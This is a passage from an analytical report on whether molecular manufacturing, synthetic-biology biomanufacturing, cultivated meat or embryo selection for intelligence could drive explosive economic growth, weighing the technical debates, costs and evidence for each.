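None of these limits rules out very fast growth from a small start. A factory that grew from 1 kilogram to 1,000 tonnes in two months would be extraordinary even if it then slowed down. But steady doubling would describe only the early growth, before the new equipment uses a noticeable share of the world's energy and materials.

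### Effects on the economy

Advocates expect an economic transformation because the technology could apply to almost every physical product. The Oxford Martin School's *Nano-solutions for the 21st Century* (2013), which Drexler wrote with Dennis Pamlin, argues that many global problems, from pollution to poverty, come from the physical limits of present technology. Changing both products and how people make them could therefore address many of these problems at once.

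But manufacturing is only part of the economy. Suppose it takes a fifth of all spending, people want goods and services in fixed proportions, and factories start to cost nothing to run. If everyone who worked in manufacturing moved to other jobs, output would rise by 25 per cent and then grow at its old rate.

Cheaper manufactured goods would raise output much more if people kept spending a fifth of their money on them. A hundredfold fall in the price of these goods relative to wages would then multiply output by about 2.5. Spread over twenty years, that would add nearly 5 percentage points to present annual growth of about 3 per cent, still a little short of the 9 per cent in Kokotajlo's question. The assumption of a constant share is also generous. In rich countries, for example, the share of income spent on food has fallen as food became cheaper, and the same could happen with manufactured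 goods.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that self-copying factories would lead to explosive growth only if machines also replaced nearly all human labour. Such factories would end the shortage of equipment, but the number of workers would still limit growth, because people would have to teach children, care for patients, negotiate contracts and install the new machines. In Davidson's growth models, explosive growth from AI depends on the same condition, so molecular manufacturing alone does not avoid the need to automate work outside the factory.

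New kinds of product might matter more than cheaper versions of old ones. *Nanosystems* describes materials more than twenty times as strong as strong steel. Drexler thinks a computer with a few megabytes of storage could fit into a cubic micrometre, about a thousandth of the volume of a human cell, and so could work inside one. Medicine based on such devices might change human life enormously without a matching rise in economic output.

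Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, expect the largest effects to be on the environment, weapons and AI. They predict only modest benefits from greater material wealth, partly because extra income improves people's lives less as they become richer. For the environment, they point to cheap solar panels and to machines that could affordably remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their ranking is a considered guess, because they do not quantify any of these effects.

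### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he argued that self-copying robots of molecular size would never arrive. Whether a chemical bond forms depends on all the atoms nearby, so he reasoned that a robot would need a separate finger to control each of them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre wide. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they held would bond to them and could not be released.

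Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours as it moves, so a machine needs to position only the molecule as a whole. Enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise chemistry without fingers, and he argued that his machines could do the same.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but then argued that enzymes work only in water and can build only things that survive in water. Living things have never made silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium, and modern technology depends on such materials. Smalley asked Drexler what would replace the many ways water helps to shape and guide molecules if he wanted enzyme-like chemistry without it.

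Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning machines would bring molecules together, replacing the random motion that does this in a liquid. Keeping the molecules apart until they reached the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Held in the right position, they would collide at the right angle more than a trillion times a second. Other atoms built into the tool could imitate the effects of a solvent or catalyst.

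In his final letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but not the desired one. The desired reaction requires the atoms to make many simultaneous movements along a particular path, which a simple push cannot control. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

The argument about fingers does not refute *Nanosystems*, because it concerns a machine the book does not propose. The claim about water is also too strong. Industry already grows diamond from hot gas with no liquid, and Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler says no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. But growing diamond from gas does not put particular atoms at chosen sites, so it does not show that Drexler's method works. Smalley's suspicion about the short list has held up best. The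 number of reactions that machines can control would determine how many products a factory could make, and only experiments can establish that number.

### The 2006 review

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, assessed molecular manufacturing in a review that Congress had requested. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) starts with the easier question of whether molecules can assemble themselves into useful materials and devices. They can, and manufacturers already use self-assembly to make membranes and medical sensors. But simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a fault rises with the number of parts until almost no finished product works. Factories and living cells avoid this problem by sorting and purifying parts between stages, or by limiting how the parts can move.

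The factories Drexler described would go well beyond self-assembly. The committee thought they would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects economically. It identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such factories would eventually perform. It also warned that experiments to support predictions of reliability did not appear to exist. It nevertheless recommended funding experiments that could test the theory, and the Foresight Institute welcomed this recommendation in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

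The lack of a known fatal error in *Nanosystems* is some evidence that the proposal would work, but weaker evidence than advocates sometimes claim, because a chemist who finds the design hopeless has little reason to spend months proving it. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence that the proposed machines were possible, but its statement is no stronger as evidence against them. Open Philanthropy's review notes that the society gave the question little space, relied on very few sources, and seemed to have the robots of *Engines of Creation* in mind. Most of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle but doubted particular parts of it.

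### Jones's six problems

The British physicist Richard Jones shifted the debate to particular components. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), he names six problems and suggests research that could help resolve each.

Drexler's gears and bearings may not keep their shape, because they are small clusters of atoms with strained bonds and a large surface area relative to their volume. Designers used software that assumes a part is stable if each atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Real surfaces often rearrange even when they meet these conditions, and some small diamond clusters develop a graphite-like coating. A part that changed slowly enough could still be useful, but the speed of change depends partly on how hot the machine becomes.

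Jones accepted the calculation in *Nanosystems* that a stiff arm can hold its tip steady to within the width of an atom despite thermal jitter. In a real machine, however, the mountings and all the other moving parts would jitter too, and he saw no simulation of a complex mechanism that included this.

Friction could produce too much heat, because small machines have a lot of surface for their volume. Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the book's figures were much too low. Extra heat would make the parts less stable.

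Drexler's motor is only a sketch. It relies on electrons jumping across a tiny gap, and the current changes exponentially with the gap's width, so small movements caused by heat could disrupt it.

The sealed factory would also need an intake that admits the right molecules and excludes practically everything else, because stray water or oxygen would damage the machinery. Pumps in living cells can distinguish between kinds of molecules, but they make errors, and Jones thinks they work only because they are flexible.

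Finally, nobody has shown how to get from present technology to the first factory. One proposal is to use microscope probes to build the first parts directly. Drexler prefers to begin with soft molecular machines that work in water and use them to make harder ones. Jones cannot see how engineers could get from the soft machines to the hard ones, because wet, flexible machines and dry, rigid ones need different environments and design principles.

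Drexler later gave a partial answer to this last problem. He would start with a machine rather like a 3D printer, made of biological molecules and accurate to about a nanometre. It would expose chosen sites so that building blocks drifting in the water could attach to them. Engineers would then add mechanical transport while keeping the water, and rely less on the water as the machines improved. At an intermediate stage, machinery would control each molecule's position while random motion turned it to the right angle. These steps would make the change gradual, but Drexler admits that he has not written extensively about the transition.

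None of Jones's objections proves that molecular manufacturing is impossible, but they show that solving the problems one at a time may not be enough, since friction affects stability and jitter affects the motor. Asked about funding, Jones said he would reject a $50 million development programme but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and review the results after two years.

### What the ribosome proves

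Both sides appeal to the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the specified order, so a chain of hundreds of amino acids usually has the right structure. Umbrello and Baum reasonably call this a proof of principle. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can follow coded instructions to build exact products, and cell growth shows that such machinery can help copy itself.

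This shows only that Snodin's core grade is possible. A bacterial ribosome adds at most about 20 amino acids a second, whereas Drexler's machines would perform a million operations a second. The ribosome works in water, where random motion brings it parts, and the finished chain folds mostly by itself. A ribosome also does not copy itself alone, since other ribosomes make its proteins and other molecules make its RNA. It is not an example of stiff machinery that works in a vacuum and makes diamond, metal or computer chips.

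In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones draws a different lesson from the same evidence, arguing that cells succeed because their machines suit the physics of their surroundings. At the molecular scale, random thermal motion constantly jostles molecules, surfaces attract each other strongly, and water is so thick relative to the machines that they stop almost at once when nothing pushes them. Cells exploit these conditions with parts that assemble themselves and change shape, whereas a design based on gears and conveyor belts has to work against the same conditions.

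Drexler could reply that evolution had to work with what already existed in cells, while engineers can choose a different environment. Birds are evidence that flight is possible, but aircraft do not flap their wings. Removing the water would remove its drag, but heat would still shake the parts and their surfaces would still stick. Jones's argument therefore does not rule out a dry factory, but it does mean that the success of cells is very little evidence that one would work.

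### The laboratory record

Researchers can already place individual atoms where they choose. In 1989 a team at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle fine enough to move single atoms, to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a metal surface. Atoms placed this way are weakly attached and stay put only at very low temperatures.

Later work with the same kind of microscope produced stronger structures. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen ones. The remaining pattern is stable at room temperature and controls where later reactions happen. In 2004 Australian scientists used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. Another team used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Of these results, that one comes closest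 to the chemistry Smalley and Drexler argued about.

These experiments are precise but very slow. The 2006 committee calculated that if the smallest details on mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that researchers have since made wires and logic gates on hydrogen-covered silicon and use similar methods for experimental quantum computers. It calls scaling up a huge barrier, since larger structures offer many more chances for something to fail. Snodin judged around 2022 that the basic technique of moving atoms had improved little since 1989.

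In DNA origami, a form of DNA nanotechnology, a long strand folds into a planned shape when shorter strands bind to chosen parts of it. One small batch can produce a trillion copies, and researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors. A typical flat piece has about 200 sites for attaching other molecules in an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The sites are nearly 7 nanometres apart on average, more than forty times the distance between bonded carbon atoms. The pieces are also soft, so many projects now coat them with metal or silica to make them last.

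Proteins offer finer control over structure. Researchers have modified a natural protein motor so that adding zinc stops it and removing the zinc starts it again. Programs such as AlphaFold have made protein shapes much easier to predict, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. But as of about 2022, nobody had demonstrated a protein machine that mechanically positions building blocks. Making one may be the first step on Drexler's preferred route.

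Chemists have also built molecular motors that do not copy natural ones, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The widest practical success has been the tiny, soft particles in Moderna's and BioNTech's mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which assemble themselves and deliver their contents to cells. These advances are valuable, but none is a machine that builds other machines.

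Little of the money spent on nanotechnology supports Drexler's goal of atomically precise manufacturing. The US government's 2015 budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but no programme focused on this goal. Snodin guessed that well-directed work received between $10 million and $100 million a year worldwide, mostly for microscope-based projects at the American company Zyvex and at Canadian Bank Note. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

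Some advocates blame the slow progress on a scientific establishment that feared the idea and withheld funding. Jones replies that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent career move, and that American critics had no power over laboratories in China. But the field has also lacked a commercial incentive, because the early steps would produce little that anyone wants to buy, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from lack of effort. Jones thinks the physics is the main obstacle, and judges that researchers have made little progress on his six problems in the twenty years since he listed them. The methods that did advance, DNA nanotechnology and molecular motors, borrow from how cells work.

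## Synthetic biology as a way of making things

Living cells already do much of what Drexler wanted from molecular factories. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of genes, cells and organisms for chosen purposes, tries to use these abilities. Its industrial side, biomanufacturing, uses living cells to make materials, food or chemicals. Brewers and bakers have shown for thousands of years that this works. People disagree about how much of the economy it could take over, and at what price.

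### How a cell becomes a producer

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually specifies one protein. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. To make a cell produce a new substance, engineers plan a chain of reactions that turns something the cell already contains into that substance. They find or design an enzyme for each step and add the genes for those enzymes to the cell. Usually they also disable reactions that would divert sugar to other uses. The altered cells grow in a tank of sugary broth. Separating the product from the cells and water afterwards can cost more than growing the cells.

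One example is thebaine, a compound from opium poppies that is a starting material for the overdose treatment Narcan. In 2015 researchers at Stanford reported yeast that made thebaine from sugar, but only a few millionths of a gram per litre. By early 2024 Antheia, a company that grew out of their work, was brewing it in 116,000-litre batches, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Each batch contained about a tonne of thebaine, enough for roughly 100 million doses. That is almost 9 grams per litre, about a million times the 2015 concentration.

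Advocates see examples like this as evidence of a general production technology, because the same kind of tank could make a different product if it held cells with different genes. According to Stanford University's review, anything engineers learn to encode in DNA could grow wherever people need it. Fermentation needs little more than electricity and sugar, and some processes use wood, methane or carbon dioxide instead of sugar. Organisms also build things far more complicated than drugs. Some bacteria grow rows of tiny magnets and some sea sponges grow glass filaments like fibre-optic cables, both at ordinary temperatures.

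Nobody knows which genes would make a cell grow a computer chip, and Smalley's point that living things have never made steel or aluminium still applies. In 2018 an American semiconductor research body published a twenty-year plan for growing computers, but its first step was only to store data in DNA. The Stanford review estimates that reaching goals like this might take $100 billion of well-managed basic research over twenty years, and notes that no such coordinated effort exists.

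### Why copying speed is not the limit

Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes under ideal conditions. If a single cell weighs one picogram (a trillionth of a gram) and its descendants keep doubling at that rate, their total weight after *t* minutes is 2^(*t*/20) picograms.

| Time | Doublings | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 36 | 0.07 grams |
| 24 hours | 72 | 4,700 tonnes |
| 29 hours 20 minutes | 88 | about 310 million tonnes |
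| 44 hours | 132 | nearly the weight of the Earth |

The bacteria would run out of food long before the last row. If they are 70 per cent water and turn half the weight of the sugar they eat into dry matter, by the 88th doubling they would have eaten about 185 million tonnes of sugar, roughly what the whole world produces in a year.

In a real tank, oxygen usually runs short first. Water in contact with air holds only about 8 milligrams of oxygen per litre, so compressors have to force air through it constantly. A good industrial tank might dissolve 3 grams of oxygen per litre every hour, and growing a gram of dry bacteria takes about a gram of oxygen. Cells that double every 20 minutes add mass at a rate of about twice their own weight per hour. Once a litre holds 1.5 grams of dry cells, they need all the oxygen the tank can supply, and growth slows.

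Heat is the next problem. Cells that use 3 grams of oxygen per litre per hour give off about 12 watts per litre, so a tank the size of Antheia's would produce about 1.4 megawatts at that rate. Larger tanks are harder to cool, because doubling every dimension gives eight times the volume but only four times the wall area. Producers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing products that cells make without oxygen. Ethanol is one, which helps explain why it is by far the largest success of industrial fermentation, at roughly 90 million tonnes a year. Government rules requiring ethanol in petrol have also helped.

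### How much sugar plastics would need

The world makes roughly 400 million tonnes of plastics a year, nearly all from oil and gas. Sugar could replace oil and gas as the raw material in at least two ways. In the first, yeast turns glucose into ethanol, and a chemical plant removes water from the ethanol to make ethylene, the building block of polyethylene. Most of the sugar's weight is lost as carbon dioxide and water, so 180 grams of glucose yield at most 56 grams of plastic. In the second, bacteria turn glucose into lactic acid with no loss of weight, and a chemical plant links the lactic acid into polylactic acid, a plastic common in 3D printing and compostable cups. This route yields at most 144 grams of plastic from the same amount of glucose.

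The table assumes that both routes reach 90 per cent of their theoretical maximum, that the world's sugar output is 180 million tonnes a year, and that a hectare of sugar cane yields 8 tonnes.

| | Polyethylene | Polylactic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar per kilogram of plastic | 3.6 kg | 1.4 kg |
| Sugar to replace all plastics | 1,430 million tonnes | 560 million tonnes |
| Compared with world sugar output | 8 times | 3 times |
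| Land under cane | 180 million hectares | 70 million hectares |

The first route would take more than a tenth of the world's cropland. The second needs much less, but polylactic acid softens at about the temperature of hot tea and could not replace every plastic. The second route would also need about 430,000 tanks, if each held 116,000 litres, produced 100 grams of lactic acid per litre and ran 100 batches a year.

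All of this is physically possible, since ethanol producers already work within a factor of ten or so of the scale required, but it would not make plastic cheaper. At 35 cents a kilogram, the sugar for a kilogram of polyethylene costs about $1.25, while ordinary polyethylene sells for about a dollar. A kilogram of polylactic acid needs only 49 cents' worth of sugar, but the producer still has to pay for fermentation, purification and the chemical plant. There may be good environmental reasons for the change, but replacing one material with another at the same price or higher does nothing for economic growth.

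Biomanufacturing might one day use electricity instead of crops to feed its microbes. The Stanford University review describes "electrobiosynthesis", which uses electricity to turn carbon from the air into simple organic molecules that microbes can eat. The approach is very immature, but it could use about a tenth as much land as farming. It would depend on cheap energy. A kilogram of sugar holds 4.3 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, so a system that captured a quarter of its electricity in food for microbes would use about 17 kilowatt-hours to match it. Even if the equipment were free, electricity would have to cost about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to compete with sugar at 35 cents a kilogram. Feeding the polylactic acid route this way would take nearly a third of the world's present electricity.

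### The estimate of 60 per cent

The most quoted forecast comes from McKinsey's *The Bio Revolution* (2020), which estimated that biology could "in principle" produce as much as 60 per cent of the physical inputs to the world economy. People often repeat the number without mentioning that about a third of those inputs, such as wood and farm animals, are already biological, so the possible change covers about 40 per cent of all inputs. They also often leave out that the estimate concerns what might be technically possible at any price. McKinsey called the full potential "a long way off".

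A second estimate in the same study is more useful for judging growth. McKinsey compiled about 400 applications, almost all scientifically feasible in 2020, that it thought likely to be commercially viable by 2050. It estimated their combined direct economic effects at $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year between 2030 and 2040. Materials, chemicals and energy, the sectors that the 60 per cent figure brings to mind, account for only 8 per cent of this total, compared with 36 per cent for agriculture and food, 35 per cent for health and 19 per cent for consumer products.

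Even the top of this range is far from a civilisational transformation. Four trillion dollars is about 3.5 per cent of present world output, and if it all counted as extra output and arrived over fifteen years, it would add a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. The real figure could be much larger, because McKinsey left out knock-on effects and applications that nobody had yet thought of. But McKinsey also judged that about 70 per cent of the potential might depend on acceptance by consumers, society and regulators. Many of the listed applications are also bound to fail, as the history of the field since 2020 suggests.

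The Stanford University review is more optimistic about the long run. It cites a valuation of the American bioeconomy at around 5 per cent of national output, and says that a doubling about every seven years would match the industry's past record. That is growth of about 10 per cent a year. If it continued while the rest of the economy grew by 2 per cent, biotechnology would be as large as everything else after about 37 years, and the whole economy would then be growing by about 6 per cent. Even this very generous extrapolation would take almost four decades to double or triple the growth rate, and would fall short of the 9 per cent in Kokotajlo's question. It also assumes an industry can keep its early pace after moving from expensive medicines to cheap materials, for which the review says lower costs will be essential.

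### What has sold

The clearest successes are products that people need in tiny amounts. Human insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982 and largely replaced insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. A person who injects 40 units a day uses about half a gram in a year. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 require even less material. A dose of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine contained 30 millionths of a gram of mRNA, so a billion doses needed only 30 kilograms. Bacteria grow the DNA template for this mRNA, then purified enzymes copy it in a tank, outside cells. At these quantities, neither the price of the sugar fed to the bacteria nor the size of the tank matters.

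Firms that tried to move from such products to bulk materials did badly. Amyris, a Californian company, first engineered yeast to make an ingredient for malaria drugs, then tried to make diesel fuel from sugar, but could not bring the cost close to that of oil. It turned to cosmetics and fragrances, where customers pay far more per kilogram, but still filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Zymergen raised about $500 million on the stock market in April 2021, largely on the promise of a biologically derived film for folding phones. That August it admitted that it expected no product revenue that year and very little the next. Ginkgo Bioworks, which designs organisms for other companies, bought Zymergen in 2022. Ginkgo was itself worth about $15 billion when it went public in 2021, and had lost well over nine-tenths of that value by 2024.

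The review from Stanford University names no failed companies but says that private investors have lost billions of dollars on American biotechnology over two decades. It suggests that the investments may have come too early, or that the United States may have relied too much on private investors, who wanted quick revenue and so pushed young companies into the market before the basic science was ready. Both explanations are plausible for Zymergen, whose product was not finished. They explain less about Amyris's fuel, because diesel sells for so little that making it profitably would have been hard even with a well-understood yeast.

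Fermented protein ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. Around 1980 the British company ICI built a fermenter of about 1.5 million litres to grow bacteria on methanol and sell them as animal feed. The engineering worked, but soya meal was cheaper, and ICI gave up within the decade. Protein from microbes grown on sugar would also cost more than soya protein. If it takes 2 kilograms of sugar to grow a kilogram of dry microbes, and half the microbes' dry weight is protein, each kilogram of protein needs about $1.40 worth of sugar at the price used above. Soya meal supplies a kilogram of protein for less than a dollar. Fermented protein can still do well as human food when people will pay for its taste or texture, as they have for the fungus-based meat substitute Quorn since the 1980s.

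### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughter, is harder to make cheaply than microbial protein. Animal cells take about a day to double and need a broth of amino acids and other expensive ingredients. They also have no immune system to protect them, so a single stray bacterium can take over the tank before the animal cells have divided once. The whole production line therefore has to be much cleaner than a brewery.

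Costs have certainly fallen. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, recalls sharing one chicken nugget with a friend in 2016, a meal that he guesses cost about $15,000. By March 2025 more than 60 people could sit down in Washington to five courses built around cultivated meatballs and salmon. But almost every figure for the cost at large scale comes from a model of a plant that does not exist yet, and the models disagree:

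- In 2021 the engineering consultant David Humbird concluded that the broth could not realistically cost less than $1 a litre, which would keep the total above $16 a kilogram, according to Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed*.
- The Dutch research group CE Delft thought that the cost could drop to $5.66 a kilogram by 2030, as Just Food's *cell based meat could be cost competitive by 2030* reported.
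- The French company Gourmey (2025) announced that the consultancy Arthur D. Little had confirmed a cost of €7 a kilogram for its own process at commercial scale, using 5,000-litre tanks.

Arthur D. Little also proposed €10 a kilogram as the point of rough parity with ordinary meat. That is about a third more than the price of beef, one of the more expensive meats, which cost €7.6 a kilogram in February 2026, according to FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026).

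The best evidence against Humbird's pessimism is a recent run on a 22,000-litre line in Australia. Green Queen's *Parima Validates Cost-Effective Commercial Cultivated Meat Production with Vow Partnership* reports that Gourmey, now part of a company called Parima, grew about a tonne of duck cells in that single run. Parima's chief executive says the company can do this "at a price that makes sense", but he is describing a product he sells. Growing loose duck cells for pâté also does not show that anyone can grow a cheap steak, and a tonne is tiny compared with the roughly one million tonnes of meat the world eats each day.

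Private investment in lab-grown meat has dropped by 95 per cent, according to Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026), and the prominent firms Meatable and Believer Meats have closed. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) attributes the decline to high costs, the difficulty of scaling up, slow regulators and sceptical consumers. Italy and Hungary have banned the product. A cheaper process would not remove the regulatory obstacles or consumers' scepticism, and McKinsey's warning about public acceptance looks well founded in this case.

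### What AI has changed

Biologists now have much better tools for reading, writing and designing DNA than they had when Amyris started. Reading is the most mature of the three. The British company Oxford Nanopore sells sequencers small enough to plug into a laptop.

Writing DNA is still slow. Most customers order it online from a central factory and wait days or weeks, and commercial gene-length DNA has improved only modestly over the past decade, according to Stanford University's review. Newer methods that use enzymes to build DNA may change this. The American company Ansa now makes pieces up to 50,000 letters long, though the genome of the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* would still need about 90 such pieces, joined without mistakes. Researchers in Shanghai have reported a way to write DNA 10,000 times more densely than current technology but have not commercialised it. In June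 2025 the Wellcome Trust put £10 million into early work on building human chromosomes from scratch.

AI has had its largest effect on design. In July 2025, Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies (proteins that attach to a chosen target), achieved a success rate of 16 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for traditional laboratory screening. Evo 2, which was trained on natural DNA sequences much as a language model is trained on text, can propose the complete genome of a virus. Researchers built some of these genomes, and a number of them worked. Such viruses could be useful in gene therapy and vaccines, but tools like Evo 2 also add to concern about engineered pathogens.

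Designing a production cell is much harder than designing a working virus, however. The viruses in this work infect bacteria, carry a few thousand letters of DNA, and depend on their host for energy, raw materials and ribosomes. Yeast has about 12 million letters and has to run its own chemistry. Even the simplest and most closely studied microbes have more than seventy genes whose purpose nobody understands, according to a Stanford University review. The review adds that nobody can reliably predict what an entirely new sequence will do, so researchers have to build and test each design. AI learned to predict protein shapes by training on decades of laboratory measurements, but no comparable model of whole cells exists yet.

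Better design therefore helps most where present cells perform badly. Thebaine yeast improved about a millionfold, and AI could make similar improvements faster for other complicated molecules. It can do much less for a bulk process that already works well. If a strain turns sugar into plastic ingredients at 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum, a perfect design would save a tenth of the sugar. The carbon in the sugar limits the yield, and software does not make steel tanks or cooling water cheaper. New enzymes that let microbes live on something cheaper than sugar, such as straw or waste gas, are more promising, but somebody would still have to collect enough of it.

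### Effects on growth

Of the three ways a technology can raise growth, cheaper inputs look the weakest for biomanufacturing at present. If chemicals and plastics take 5 per cent of all spending, then by the formula used for energy, halving their price would give a one-time rise in output of a little under 4 per cent. Fermentation is not about to halve the price of anything on that scale. It may create materials with new uses, which the formula would miss, and the comparison with steam and railways gives advocates the most hope here.

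In a fermentation plant only the cells copy themselves, and cells are not scarce. A thimbleful of yeast can fill a large tank within days, while building and supplying another tank takes months or years and requires steel, pumps, builders and more sugar. Production capacity can therefore double only as fast as people can build factories and grow crops. Drexler's factory differs because it would make its own machinery. Crops, trees and algae come closer to his idea, since they grow their own equipment and need no tank, but they need land and sunlight and cannot keep doubling once they fill the available land.

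That leaves faster discovery, and the case for it is strongest in medicine. McKinsey estimated that science conceivable in 2020 could address at least 45 per cent of the world's burden of disease. Even half of that would change human life more than cheap plastics would, though much of the benefit would not appear in economic output. AI shortens only part of the work. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and design takes two of them, instant design still leaves eight. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome became public in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after eleven months of testing and manufacturing work, which was extraordinarily fast for the industry.

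## Enhanced human intelligence and brain emulation

If biotechnology could give parents much more intelligent children, those children might eventually speed up research enough to transform society without any machine intelligence. Copying a scientist's brain into a computer might speed up research as much. The copy would be a general machine intelligence, although its makers would not need to understand how intelligence works.

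### More and better researchers

The argument for enhancement is that discovery depends on the number and ability of researchers. Bostrom imagined a drug that improved the thinking of the world's ten million scientists by 1 per cent. Nobody would notice the effect in one person, but science would gain about as much as from 100,000 extra scientists.

A common type of growth model shows how raising researchers' average ability might affect output. In this model, the stock of ideas *A* grows at the rate *g* = *cqN*/*A*^β, where *N* is the number of researchers, *q* is their average ability, *c* is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. Suppose output per head is proportional to *A* and *N* grows steadily. Doubling *q* then speeds up growth only for a time, as in the theory Davidson favours, and eventually leaves output per head 2^(1/β) times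 as high as it would otherwise have been.

For β = 3, which is close to a well-known estimate for the United States, that is a gain of 26 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent a year would jump to 4 per cent, fall to 3 per cent after about seven years, and then drift back towards 2 per cent. Researchers would have to become 27,000 times as productive to match the thirtyfold rise in output per head between 1800 and 2000. Enhanced researchers might keep growth high by inventing ever better methods of enhancement, though each round would need a new generation of children.

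The model treats one brilliant researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones. This may understate the contribution of exceptional people, because there may be problems that no number of ordinary researchers could solve. But there is little historical evidence of a large effect. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, while output per head in the richest countries kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Psychologists dispute how much of the rise in scores was a real gain in ability, so this is only weak evidence against a large effect.

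### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and the parents have to choose which to implant. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic differences. Embryo selection for intelligence means implanting the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a random choice is

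gain = *E*(*n*) × *S* × *r*

where *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, *S* is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, and *r* is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings. For ten embryos *E*(*n*) is 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, and about half of the variance lies within families, so *S* is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points.

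*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculates how much selecting embryos with an ideal genetic predictor could raise IQ. It assumes that predicted IQ varies among embryos from the same parents with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is correct if additive genetic differences account for half of all variation in IQ and the predictor captures all of them. The best of ten embryos would then be 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) above the average. Returns diminish with larger batches, and the best of a hundred would be 18.8 points above the average.

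Real scores are much less accurate, and estimates of their accuracy differ. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the most that any score of this type could explain at 14 per cent of the differences between siblings, and the share that published scores explain at 4.9 per cent. The American startup Nucleus Genomics claims about 19 per cent for a model it announced in September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The accuracy *r* is the square root of each share.

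| Score | Share explained | *r* | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 | Gain from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 50% | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 0.44 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Published scores | 4.9% | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Nucleus advertises 14 IQ points for ten embryos, but that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the batch. Parents who did not test would choose roughly at random, so the company's figure implies a benefit of about 7 points.

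Nucleus appears to exceed Gusev's ceiling mainly because it corrects for noise in the test. The UK Biobank, a British research database, measured reasoning with a 13-question test, and the scores of people who took it twice correlated at only about 0.61. Without the correction, Nucleus's 19 per cent would be about 12 per cent, and the gain from ten embryos would be about 5.5 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents care more about a child's ability than its score on a short test, but it would raise Gusev's ceiling too.

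Even 7 points would be a modest advantage for one child. By the same arithmetic, an unselected sibling would be more intelligent than the selected child about three times in ten. Assuming ten usable embryos is also optimistic, and some embryos fail to become babies.

### What companies sell, and what critics dispute

Parents can already pay to have embryos screened for predicted IQ. Nucleus began selling these predictions in mid-2025, and its competitor Herasight followed with a predictor that it said was worth about 6 IQ points with five embryos and up to 9 with twenty. Scott Alexander's blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) lists prices of $9,249 for Nucleus and $53,250 for Herasight, on top of about $15,000 for IVF in the United States, and estimates Nucleus's gain at only about 1 point. Herasight was still screening embryos for IQ, height and longevity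 when American public radio reported on the industry in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026).

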